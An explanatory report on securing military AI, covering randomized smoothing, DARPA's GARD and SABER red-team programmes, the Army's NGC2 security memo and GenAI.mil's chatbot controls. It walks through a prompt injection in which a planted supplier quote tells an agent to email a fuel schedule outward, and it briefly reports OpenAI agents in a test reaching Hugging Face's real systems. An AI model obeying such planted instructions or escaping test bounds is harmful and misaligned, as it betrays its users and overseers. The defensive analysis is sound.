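No change with an ℓ2 norm below R can alter the final answer, where

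R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The strength of the noise is σ. The most common answer has probability pA on a noisy copy, and the runner-up has probability pB. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle: about 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

An attacker could therefore change one pixel by 163 of the usual 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 5 steps each, and the answer would stay the same. This holds even if the attacker knows the defence and has the weights. In practice the computer estimates pA and pB from a sample of noisy copies, which leaves a small chance that the calculated radius is too large. The user can make that chance as small as needed by running more copies.

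The noise makes the model less accurate on unaltered pictures. Cohen and colleagues measured the loss on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Guaranteed radius | Noise (σ) | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct, with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Painting a vehicle changes the image by far more than these radii. Suppose a truck's roof covers 400 pixels of a black-and-white frame and the paint changes each of them by 100 brightness steps out of 255. The ℓ2 norm of the change is √400 × 100 ÷ 255 ≈ 7.8, about twelve times the radius in the worked example. With the same probabilities, the guarantee would cover this change only if σ were about 6. That is six times the whole range from black to white, and no model could find a truck in that much noise.

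The guarantee also applies to the picture the camera takes, and it covers only the stability of the model's answer. If a truck in that picture already has a pattern that makes the model answer "no vehicle", smoothing may certify that wrong answer as stable.

Later researchers have extended smoothing to sets of changes with other shapes, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), while others have published negative results about the method. An armed force that wanted a guarantee against paint would still have to specify in advance the patterns, angles and light the guarantee should cover. It would also need a fast computer, because at 1,000 noisy copies per frame and ten frames a second, the drone would have to run its model 10,000 times a second.

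### What GARD left behind

When DARPA (2019) launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), it gave the example of an altered stop sign. A person could still read the sign, but the model in a self-driving car mistook it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. DARPA criticised existing defences for protecting only against specific attacks that their designers had chosen beforehand.

DARPA's *GARD* web page describes a programme to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable and to build defences against broad categories of attack. DARPA also wanted to test those defences in realistic scenarios, because it thought the usual measures were simplistic and might have little to do with security. One team, led by Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked on "coherence techniques", which check whether the parts of a scene fit together (Intel, 2020).

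GARD's researchers released four sets of tools and materials:

- Armory, a virtual testbed where researchers can run a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and repeat the test;
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences that, as DARPA (2021) notes, began outside the programme;
- APRICOT, a dataset for measuring how well printed patches deceive object-finding models in real scenes;
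- a self-study collection from Google Research with "test dummies", each of which represents a common approach to building a defence.

The test dummies address the risk that researchers who invent a defence will attack it less cleverly than an enemy would and conclude that it works. GARD's manager wanted researchers to learn "how to avoid common mistakes" of this sort, according to ExecutiveGov (2021).

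DARPA handed GARD's defensive technology to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Two Six Technologies' *Armory-library*, funded by DARPA and the Army, succeeds GARD's testbed.

These tools are GARD's clearest public result. The programme's more ambitious aim was a defence that works against broad categories of attack, but DARPA's list of what the programme produced for other researchers doesn't include one. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, Bruce Draper, then the programme's manager, described methods for defending trained models as "brand new".

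### SABER's attacks on complete vehicles

A virtual testbed can't show how well a painted pattern works when seen through dust from a moving vehicle. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says researchers have demonstrated most attacks in laboratories where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. Those results may exaggerate the danger, because a real pattern gets muddy and the camera may see it from a bad angle, or understate it, because a real enemy can combine a pattern with jamming or hacking. DARPA's *SABER* programme page says the operational risks "remain largely unknown".

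DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack systems in the conditions where soldiers would use them. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a briefing by the programme's manager, identifies eight points of attack, including the scenes that supply training data, the sensors, the links that carry sensor data, and the model. Bastian told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model".

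The red team may hack or jam a system, but only to make its AI fail. A hack that only switches off a vehicle's engine would be out of scope. Language models are also out of scope, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

Bastian planned two exercises of nine months each. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a ground vehicle that drives itself across country. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail a reconnaissance or strike mission. Each exercise has four experiments, and Bastian's formula scores the red team after each one:

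effectiveness = 1 ÷ (wP × P + wT × T + wC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each converted to a common scale, and the three weights add up to 1. The red team is supposed to be 20% above its starting score by the third experiment, with a goal of 40% by the fourth.

Suppose a vehicle that normally averages 20 km/h slows to 12 km/h under attack, so P = 0.6. If T and C are both 0.5 and the weights are equal, the score is about 1.88. If the team then halves its time and cost without slowing the vehicle any further, the score rises 45% to 2.73, which passes the 40% goal. Cheaper attacks are a real danger, so it makes sense for the score to reflect them. But the score measures the attackers' progress, and an official deciding whether to field the vehicle would also need to know its speed under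 attack.

No results from the exercises appear to be public, and the news so far is about contracts. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million award to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

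DARPA announced SABER in March 2025 as a 24-month programme, but Kitware's contract could run until 2028. SABER is meant to assess systems that forces could deploy within one to three years, so some may enter service before the red team has finished. DARPA already describes the technology from RACER, its programme for self-driving off-road vehicles, as ready for transition.

### A second kind of sensor

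Without such results, a force has good reason to put other checks around the model. A thermal camera can detect a warm engine under a painted bonnet, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can detect a truck's shape whatever its colour. SABER's ground vehicle has both, along with radar and an ordinary camera. Its drone has an ordinary camera and an optional thermal one. Good results on the ground vehicle would therefore be weak evidence of how a drone with only one kind of sensor would perform.

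How much a second sensor helps depends on how the software combines the two sensors' readings. Suppose a disguise hides a truck from each sensor 30% of the time, a decoy fools each sensor 20% of the time, and the sensors fail independently.

| Rule for reporting a vehicle | Disguised trucks missed | Decoys reported |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 30% | 20% |
| Either of two sensors detects it | 9% | 36% |
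| Both sensors detect it | 51% | 4% |

Neither two-sensor rule improves both figures. A reconnaissance unit might accept more decoys to miss fewer trucks, while a drone that fires on what it finds should require both sensors to agree. An enemy who learns which rule is in use can choose between disguises and decoys accordingly.

The sensors may also fail together. A net that blocks both heat and light hides a truck from both cameras, and a decoy with a heater inside can fool both. Training can also create a shared weakness. If labellers draw boxes on the ordinary video and software copies them to the matching thermal pictures, a truck someone deliberately leaves unlabelled in the video will be unlabelled in the thermal pictures too. The rates in the table assume that the sensors fail independently, so they leave out these common-cause failures.

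A second model looking at the same picture is a weaker check than a second sensor. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the defended model misclassified 36% of the pictures from attackers with no direct access to it, though it would have got some of those wrong anyway. Such attackers may know only roughly how a model is built and what data its developers used. If a force trains two vehicle-detection models on the same footage, both may learn to rely on the same feature, such as the outline of a windscreen, and one pattern could defeat both. The force could reduce the overlap by using footage from different places, labelled by different people, but it would have to test both models against the same disguises to know whether that had worked.

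Several vehicles can also compare what they detect, which helps if an enemy has taken over one of them and is sending false reports. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) tests software that estimates how far to trust each source. Its method, coincidentally also called SABER, separated false reports from honest ones better than a rival method called MATE in every type of attack tested. But if all the vehicles run the same model, a painted truck may deceive every one of them, and their reports would then be consistent but wrong even if no vehicle had been taken over.

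### Tracking from frame to frame

Tracking software links detections across frames, so it can keep following a truck that the model misses for a tenth of a second. If the model misses an ordinary truck in 20% of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in ten frames in a row is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

That calculation fails against a painted pattern because the paint is on the roof in every frame, so a pattern that fools the model once may well fool it ten times. If the model never detects the truck, the tracker has nothing to follow. Tracking is more useful when the pattern works only from some angles, because the drone can circle or change height until the model detects the truck, and the tracker follows it from then on.

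A tracker can also raise an alarm when detections change implausibly, for example when a truck disappears on an open road. The alarm helps only if somebody investigates it, preferably by looking at the original video instead of running the same model on it again.

### What the operator sees

People are hard to fool with patterns designed to deceive a model, so human confirmation fails in different ways from the software. How much protection it adds depends on what the person sees. In a test at Fort Knox, Kentucky, four RACER ground vehicles searched for targets as a team, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 275 metres away. The vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves, but "they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger", a DARPA adviser said in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*.

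Each detection reached the operator as a cropped image, according to OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*. This is a good layer against false detections because, if the model mistakes a farm tractor for a rocket launcher, the operator can look at the crop and refuse to fire.

Having an operator check the model's image crops gives no protection against missed targets if the operator sees nothing else, because the model produces no crop of a truck it hasn't found. Suppose 20 enemy trucks pass and a painted pattern hides 12 of them from the model. The operator receives eight crops and correctly confirms all eight, but the other 12 trucks get through. A second operator would not help, because he would receive the same eight crops.

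The operator could also look at some whole frames, including ones in which the model found nothing. One frame every five seconds would give him about two chances to notice a truck that stayed in view for ten seconds. With four vehicles, that is 48 pictures a minute, too many for one person to study while also deciding whether to fire. A separate analyst could study them, or the software could send fewer frames and choose them at random, so that the enemy couldn't predict which ones a person would check. Choosing frames by the model's confidence would be a mistake, because a successful pattern may cause the model to report an empty road with high confidence.

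## The security review of the Army's battlefield command platform

An operator who confirms a drone's targets depends on a command network to deliver the drone's pictures and carry back his answer. An intruder in that network can delete the detection of a truck or move the truck on the map without disguising the truck itself. The US Army is replacing its older command networks with Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). In September 2025 the official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype found that it lacked some of the most basic layers of security.

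### What NGC2 connects

The Army's older systems each handled a single function, such as artillery, supplies or airspace. NGC2 combines their data, so a commander can see his own units, the enemy's reported positions and the remaining ammunition in one place. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office for Congress, divides the platform into four parts:

- transport, which consists of the radios and satellite links that move data;
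- infrastructure, which is the computers and storage, both in the cloud and in the field;
- data, which is a common source of information for every application, with AI services that analyse and share it;
- applications, which are the tools soldiers use, such as maps and planning software.

The Army uses "layers" to mean parts of the platform, not layers of protection. An intruder who controls the data layer can send false information to every application without breaking into any of them.

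Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract in July 2025 to build a prototype of the platform for the 4th Infantry Division. Its partners were Microsoft, the data-analysis company Palantir and four smaller companies, according to Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype*. Lockheed Martin built a second version for the 25th Infantry Division. In June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of the data layer for both divisions, according to the US Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* reported that Anduril's Lattice software will carry AI models and outside applications as well as data. By August the platform had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield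 future*.

### The memo of 5 September 2025

Anduril had a prototype working in a field test eight weeks after it won the contract. On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed a memo about the platform's security. Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, broke the story in Breaking Defense. A Reuters report, BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, gives the main findings:

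- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or job.
- The platform kept no log of what users did.
- It hosted outside applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

Chiulli concluded that an adversary could well gain "persistent undetectable access" and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". He also saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

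The two counts are not directly comparable, because the 25 flaws already had a high rating, while the 600 or more in the other three applications still had to be assessed. Automated scanners report many weaknesses that no attacker could use in practice. At 20 minutes each, 600 entries would take one reviewer five weeks, and until that review was finished nobody could tell which were dangerous.

These failures were unrelated to AI, and the Army already had rules on all three subjects. In spring 2025, a US Army (2025) memorandum updated the list of critical security controls to 58, including controls on access and auditing. Under another policy, which ExecutiveGov summarised that February, authorising officials were to weigh the risks of software, and system owners were to use existing third-party assessments. The Army would therefore not have had to examine every outside application from scratch.

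### One stolen account

Suppose an enemy tricks a supply sergeant into typing his password on a fake login page. The sergeant's job requires three of the platform's 40 applications.

The intruder first logs in with the sergeant's account. The account is genuine, so access rules don't stop him, and neither does a check of the software. Logs might show the sergeant logging in from two places at once, but somebody has to notice. A US Army (2025) policy on logs for business software warns that the volume of logs can overwhelm people who lack the skill to interpret them.

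The intruder then browses the platform. Role-based access control assigns permissions to jobs instead of individuals, so someone in a supply role might be able to open data on ammunition stocks and delivery routes but not intelligence reports or artillery targets. A separate rule would check the sergeant's clearance. In the September prototype, neither rule would have stopped the intruder from opening everything.

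If a man who normally opens 50 supply records a day starts copying intelligence reports, a log could show that he has opened 5,000 of them. Without a log, the division would have no such warning and no way to find out later what he took, so it would have to assume that he had read all its plans.

Next the intruder uses a flaw in an outside application to run his own program on the computer that hosts it. He no longer needs the sergeant's account, so the program keeps running even if the sergeant reports the theft and changes his password. An assessment might have found the flaw, and the vendor could have fixed it before the application joined the platform.

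Finally, the attacker marks an intact bridge as destroyed, and a brigade takes a longer road where the enemy is waiting. If he made the change through the sergeant's account, a rule that let supply staff read the map but not edit it would have blocked him. A log would have shown which account or program made the change, so staff could have reversed it and looked for others.

Each missing layer makes the other gaps more dangerous. Suppose 5% of unassessed applications have a flaw that this intruder can exploit, and that assessment reduces the share to 1%. The table shows the chance that he finds at least one such flaw among the applications he can open.

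| Outside software | All 40 applications open to him | Only the sergeant's three |
|---|---|---|
| Not assessed | 87% | 14% |
| Assessed | 33% | 3% |

Logs reduce the risk further. If the intruder needs 20 days and analysts have a 5% chance of noticing him each day, he has about a 36% chance of finishing unnoticed. With all three layers, his chance of succeeding undetected is about 1%, compared with 87% without any of them. This assumes that the layers fail independently, which they wouldn't if one administrator could change roles, approve applications and delete logs.

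### What happens to the AI protections

The same intruder can get around most of the protections designed for AI. Even if adversarial training helps a model detect a truck painted to fool it, he can delete the detection. He can also rewrite a language model's summary after a filter has removed hidden instructions from the incoming reports. Retrieval software that checks each analyst's clearance gives no protection if the platform treats every user as cleared for everything. Limits on how many questions each person may ask a model can't be enforced without a record of who asked them.

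The damage can also outlast the battle. If the Army trains its next vehicle-recognition model on detections stored in NGC2, false entries would poison the training data, and without logs nobody could trace them to the stolen account.

A signature on a model file is an exception, because the signing key can stay with the contractor, outside the platform. The intruder can't forge the signature but might be able to disable the program that checks it.

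Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, called data "the new ammunition" in October 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. The prototype lacked equivalents of the locked bunkers, the register of who takes what, and the inspections of deliveries that protect an ammunition depot.

### The replies

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army and the vendor find and reduce the risks. Collins (2025) reported in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* that he said they had dealt with the problems immediately. Stone (2025) reported in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* that, in an interview about four weeks after the memo, he said he thought "only one application" still had vulnerabilities.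 He added that many of the fixes had taken days or weeks.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already addressed the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir replied that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". Both companies had a commercial interest in reassuring people, and Palantir's shares closed 7.5% lower on the day of the Reuters story.

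Palantir's reply could be accurate without addressing the memo's warning. Chiulli's warning covered the whole platform and the outside applications on it, and a platform can give every user too much access even if no component has a flaw in its code. Garciga's remark about one application concerns only the third finding.

Vendors could plausibly correct known flaws in four weeks. Access rules usually take longer, because somebody has to decide what each job in a division needs and then test that the rules don't lock out a soldier in an emergency. Anduril's general assurance covers the access rules, but the published replies don't describe what the company did about them.

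The Army deserves some credit for the timing. Chiulli reviewed the platform about two months into the contract, when changes were still fairly easy to make and only units in training depended on it. His bluntness doesn't seem to have harmed his career, since the US Army website listed him as acting chief information officer by February 2026.

### Scanning and quarantine in 2026

By August 2026 officials were describing a much stricter system. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's purchases of command systems, told Axios that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the operational environment. Rey said security teams still scan software while it is in use. Army Cyber Command has assessed the platform's defences alongside the exercises over the past year and passed its findings to the developers.

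These measures directly address the memo's third finding. Army leaders also told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning and that they had excluded vendors who couldn't meet the requirements. Those claims are hard to reconcile with Chiulli's finding that the prototype hosted applications nobody in the Army had assessed.

In a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators examined the problem. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division described the incident to Axios, which did not report what the investigators concluded. His description is some evidence that the platform now monitors what applications do, but it is little evidence about whether the platform records what users do. An intruder who used the sergeant's account in ordinary ways might not make any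 application behave unusually.

Automatic quarantine can also cause harm. If the monitoring wrongly isolated each of 40 applications once in 1,000 days, a division would lose an application about every 25 days, possibly the one that clears aircraft from the path of artillery fire. An enemy who learned what triggers the quarantine could cause it deliberately. Commanders therefore need a quick way to restore an application, and soldiers need a way to work without it. Because they were still learning to use their tablets, some soldiers at the July exercise kept maps on whiteboards, which are slow but cannot be hacked.

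### Logging in with gloves on

An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long, complex passwords, in combat gloves and inside moving vehicles. A soldier who has a 5% chance of mistyping each character will get a 15-character password wrong more than half the time. Commanders persuaded the vendors to let soldiers log in once, with other security checks running in the background.

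The old rule was probably less secure than it looked. Soldiers under fire who can't get past a login screen have good reason to leave tablets unlocked, share an account or tape the password to the dashboard. If they share an account, no one can tell from the log who did what.

But a single login leaves the tablet unlocked for longer, and an enemy who captures it may not need a password. Checks that run in the background could reduce that risk, for example by locking a tablet that moves too far from its vehicle. Role-based access matters even more, because a rifleman's tablet that shows only nearby units would give the enemy far less than one that opens every application in the division.

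Security similarly trades off against speed of development. Zach Kramer of Anduril said the company was not waiting to build "some sort of perfect system", according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). Dan Driscoll, then secretary of the Army, said in the US Army's *Army leaders* (2026) that the greater risk was moving too slowly. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, argued that taking a finished platform apart to scan it "would take forever".

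Their case is strong for flaws in code, which vendors can correct in the next update, but weaker for access rules and logs. If developers build 40 applications on the assumption that every user can read everything, adding roles later may mean changing all 40.

### Expansion across the Army

The platform is spreading quickly. In May 2026, the 4th Infantry Division used over 160 field computers and 2,500 devices in an exercise under simulated cyber and electronic attack, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). After a larger exercise in July, the Army declared the platform, known as NGC2, ready to scale. Lawrence (2026) reported in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* that the corps had begun to receive the platform's basic parts by September.

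On 30 September the Army awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, beginning with I Corps in the Pacific. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes the company's description of units thousands of miles apart with intermittent communications. Those conditions weaken access rules and logs. If headquarters cancels the sergeant's stolen account, a field computer that has lost its link will keep accepting it until the link returns. Its logs also stay on the device, where analysts can't see them. Making permissions expire after a day or two without contact would help, but an enemy could then lock out legitimate users by jamming the link for that long, just as jamming could trigger a drone set to erase its key when it loses its link.

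In October the Army also hired nine companies to build more applications, at a cost of $93.6 million for the first year, according to Ceder's (2026) *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*. The tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

### What independent testers have confirmed

No independent test of the security fixes appears to be public. GAO reviewed the programme until August 2026 but examined its schedule and cost. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, has no chapter on NGC2. That isn't surprising, because the fiscal year ended less than four weeks after Chiulli signed the memo.

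The Army Test and Evaluation Command has come closest to an independent review of the platform. It reports to the Army's vice chief of staff, which gives it some independence from the officials who buy the platform, though it is still part of the Army. According to GAO's summary, the command's report on an exercise in January and February 2026 found that the main functions worked but left a review of system vulnerabilities to later tests.

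Christopher Nelson, an officer in the command, said in AFCEA's *Army Seeks Solutions for Evaluating New Technologies* that the command had never evaluated a data layer because the Army had never had one. "Evaluating AI is tough," he added, and he asked companies for ideas. He also insisted that frequent early tests can be both fast and rigorous. That may well be true for tests of access rules and logs, which testers have known how to check for decades.

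Other tests covered different problems. Breaking Defense's *What's next for Army's ambitious Next Gen C2 effort* (2025) reports that Ellis planned to use red teams during the winter exercises to test whether an enemy could find the division by its radio signals. The May exercise included cyber attacks, but the Army's announcement doesn't give their results. Soldiers at the July exercise described overheated equipment and lost connections to a reporter who spent four days there for DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026). Their accounts are useful outside evidence about reliability, but a reporter visiting a command post can't check whether the platform logs users' activity.

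The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that a defence bill would withhold half of the programme's development money until Congress had evidence that the system works. A fairly inexpensive test could provide evidence about its security. The Army could give an outside red team an ordinary supply account and a week to open as many applications and change as many records as it could. The Army would then measure how much of the team's activity the division's analysts could reconstruct from the logs.

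## GenAI.mil: runtime controls on chatbots and agents

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's main portal for commercial chatbots, and even a supply clerk with an ordinary office account can use it. Its users did not train the models and can't inspect the weights, so their security depends heavily on runtime controls. The portal is for office work, and Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that Pentagon and OpenAI officials don't want to use its models for combat.

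The work can still be sensitive. GenAI.mil accepts controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the government must protect even though it is not secret. According to Military Times (2026), nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the portal to produce a complete exercise order in six weeks, a task that usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months. An enemy who obtained such orders could learn how American commanders plan.

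### Users, models and agents

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 it added military versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. More than 3 million military staff, civilians and contractors are eligible to use the portal. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported over one million users after two months, and the total had passed 1.7 million when the new models arrived. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) cited a senior official for that figure on 24 September. If both counts are right, roughly 300,000 or more people first tried the portal in under four weeks, though the department may have changed how it counts.

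Anthropic's Claude was meant to join them. The company wanted the contract to bar the model's use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon demanded freedom to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless", according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

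Users of the portal choose one of three models for each task, so the models don't act as three layers of defence. The choice may even help a disloyal employee, who can take a request that one model refuses to another. If each model wrongly answers 10% of harmful requests, and the failures are independent, someone who tries all three gets an answer 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of the time.

GenAI.mil also offers agents, which are language models that can use tools to do things such as open files or send messages. In March 2026 the Pentagon added Google's Agent Designer, which lets people who can't program build agents by describing what they want. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reported more than 103,000 agents and 1.1 million sessions in under five weeks, or about 11 per agent. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (renamed, as covered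 in ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*), later counted hundreds of thousands of agents. A Google-sponsored Defense One page, *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, puts the number above half a million.

According to the announcement in DefenseScoop (2026), these agents can perform multi-step tasks, use various data sources and be shared directly with a whole team. One badly built agent could therefore expose many people's files. At 11 sessions each, many agents are probably forgotten experiments that someone still has to find and remove.

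### The restrictions that suppliers lifted

An AI company can restrict a customer through contract terms and through refusals that it trains into the model. Accounts differ on which of these the suppliers gave up for GenAI.mil. In February 2026, The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters report that OpenAI had agreed to remove many of its typical user restrictions, though some guardrails remained, and that Google and xAI had made similar deals. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that Google and xAI had removed some restrictions in their models, while OpenAI had kept its standard guardrails and accepted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses".

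Both accounts of OpenAI could be correct if the company relaxed its contract rules without changing what the model refuses. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) fits that reading, since it promises safeguards in the model and the platform while "supporting all lawful uses". None of the three suppliers appears to have published a list of what it removed. OpenAI's February agreement covered only unclassified work, and its classified deployment has separate terms.

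Lifting a restriction doesn't always weaken security. A civilian chatbot might refuse to discuss how to store artillery shells, which an ammunition clerk has to know. Contract rules don't stop an intruder who has stolen the clerk's account, but a trained refusal might, so removing that refusal takes away a layer of defence, though a weak one.

### Published and unpublished controls

The Pentagon has accredited all three products at Impact Level 5 (IL5), its highest cloud-security level for sensitive unclassified data. OpenAI says that data on the portal stays inside the government environment and is not used to train its public or commercial models. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) limits use to government-issued equipment, bars classified, personal and health information, and holds users accountable for what they produce.

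The ban on personal information may depend mostly on users' judgement. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that staff could use ChatGPT to fill in travel forms, which normally contain the traveller's name and often other personal details. Unless software checks each upload, someone among 3 million people will submit a form that breaks the rule.

A former defence official told Nextgov that, for the security tests, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds the environment for each model, and the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. The Pentagon has not published the results. A serving official told Breaking Defense that the IL5 authorisation showed agents met "rigorous security controls". The authorisation is good evidence about how the cloud stores and separates data, but weaker evidence about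 what an agent will do after reading a hostile document.

The following details are also not public:

- which filters screen requests and answers, and how often they are wrong;
- which tools agents can use, and whether they can send email;
- whether an agent gets all of its user's access rights;
- which actions need a person's approval;
- what the logs record, who reads them and how long the Pentagon keeps them.

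Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* gives a hint about filters on GenAI.mil, although it covers Impact Level 4, one level lower. In July 2026 it listed Model Armor, a Google service that screens requests and answers, as authorised for civilian agencies. At Level 4 it marked the service "3PAO", which usually means an outside assessor and suggests that the assessment was unfinished. The guidance includes instructions for turning Model Armor off at that level, so a customer who followed them would satisfy the rules but lose the screening. GenAI.mil may have a different arrangement.

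Some secrecy is reasonable, because an attacker who knew a filter's exact settings could plan around them. But the Air Force disclosed more about NIPRGPT, an earlier chatbot that the Marine Corps message describes as closing down. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) withheld the system's architecture but confirmed that users logged in with multifactor authentication, that the system logged and audited every interaction, and that a certified red team had attacked both the models and the infrastructure. The Pentagon could publish a similar document for GenAI.mil without helping an enemy much. When the portal opened, the office responsible for it did not answer detailed questions from DefenseScoop.

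### Identity and network

Suppose a supply officer builds an agent that reads suppliers' quotes and emails a price comparison to her deputy. The folder holding the quotes also contains a fuel-delivery schedule for several bases. An enemy has altered one of the quotes to include a hidden instruction to send the schedule to an outside address.

The first layer checks who is using the system and from which computer. It keeps out unauthorised users and can limit the officer to the files her job requires. It does not stop this attack, because the enemy never logs in. His text arrives inside a document that the officer, who has logged in properly, has good reason to open.

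Network rules can help more. If the portal let agents email only military addresses, the schedule would stay inside the department. However, a supply officer also has to write to suppliers, so somebody would probably ask for an exception.

The network also lets in outside text. According to CDAO's launch announcement, Gemini grounds its answers in Google Search, meaning that it looks up web pages and uses what it finds. An enemy could plant an instruction on a page that officers are likely to search for. Searches can also send information out, since a query such as "fuel suppliers near" followed by a base's name reveals something to whoever receives it. ChatGPT's military version has what DefenseScoop's source called an "Offline Search capability". If it searches a stored copy of the web, as the name suggests, queries would not leave the network, but the copy could still contain a planted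 page.

The NSA has good reason to look for ways a model could escape. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test reached the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the evaluation organisation METR reported in August.

### Refusals learned in training

Developers train a chatbot to refuse certain requests by rewarding it for refusing harmful examples and answering harmless ones helpfully. The tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, so it works wherever the model runs and needs no extra software. However, the model may refuse a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, or answer a harmful one phrased in an unfamiliar way.

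Prompt injection is particularly hard to prevent this way. An ordinary database program can keep its commands separate from the records it stores, so a customer's name never runs as a command. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the officer's request and the supplier's quote as one long sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give more weight to the officer's words than to the quote. But the model has only learned to treat the parts differently, and no mechanism forces it to.

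The hidden instruction is even harder to recognise because it asks for something ordinary. Emailing a delivery schedule is normal office work, and it becomes an attack only because the enemy, not the officer, asked for it. A request for help with a nerve agent, by contrast, is harmful whoever makes it. To refuse correctly, the model has to determine who wrote each sentence and whether that person had the authority to give orders.

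Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal said at a conference in October that "you can't expect the model to protect itself," according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026). He recommended a gateway outside the model that monitors what goes in and out and can cut off access. Fortinet sells security products, but his reasoning follows from how the models work.

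### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier here is a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them. The most detailed public measurements come from Anthropic, whose models are not on GenAI.mil. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system for blocking dangerous scientific information, mainly about chemical and biological weapons. Researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They used a language model to turn the list into many example conversations, then trained two classifiers on them. One screened each request, and the other scored the answer as the chatbot wrote it and could stop it partway through.

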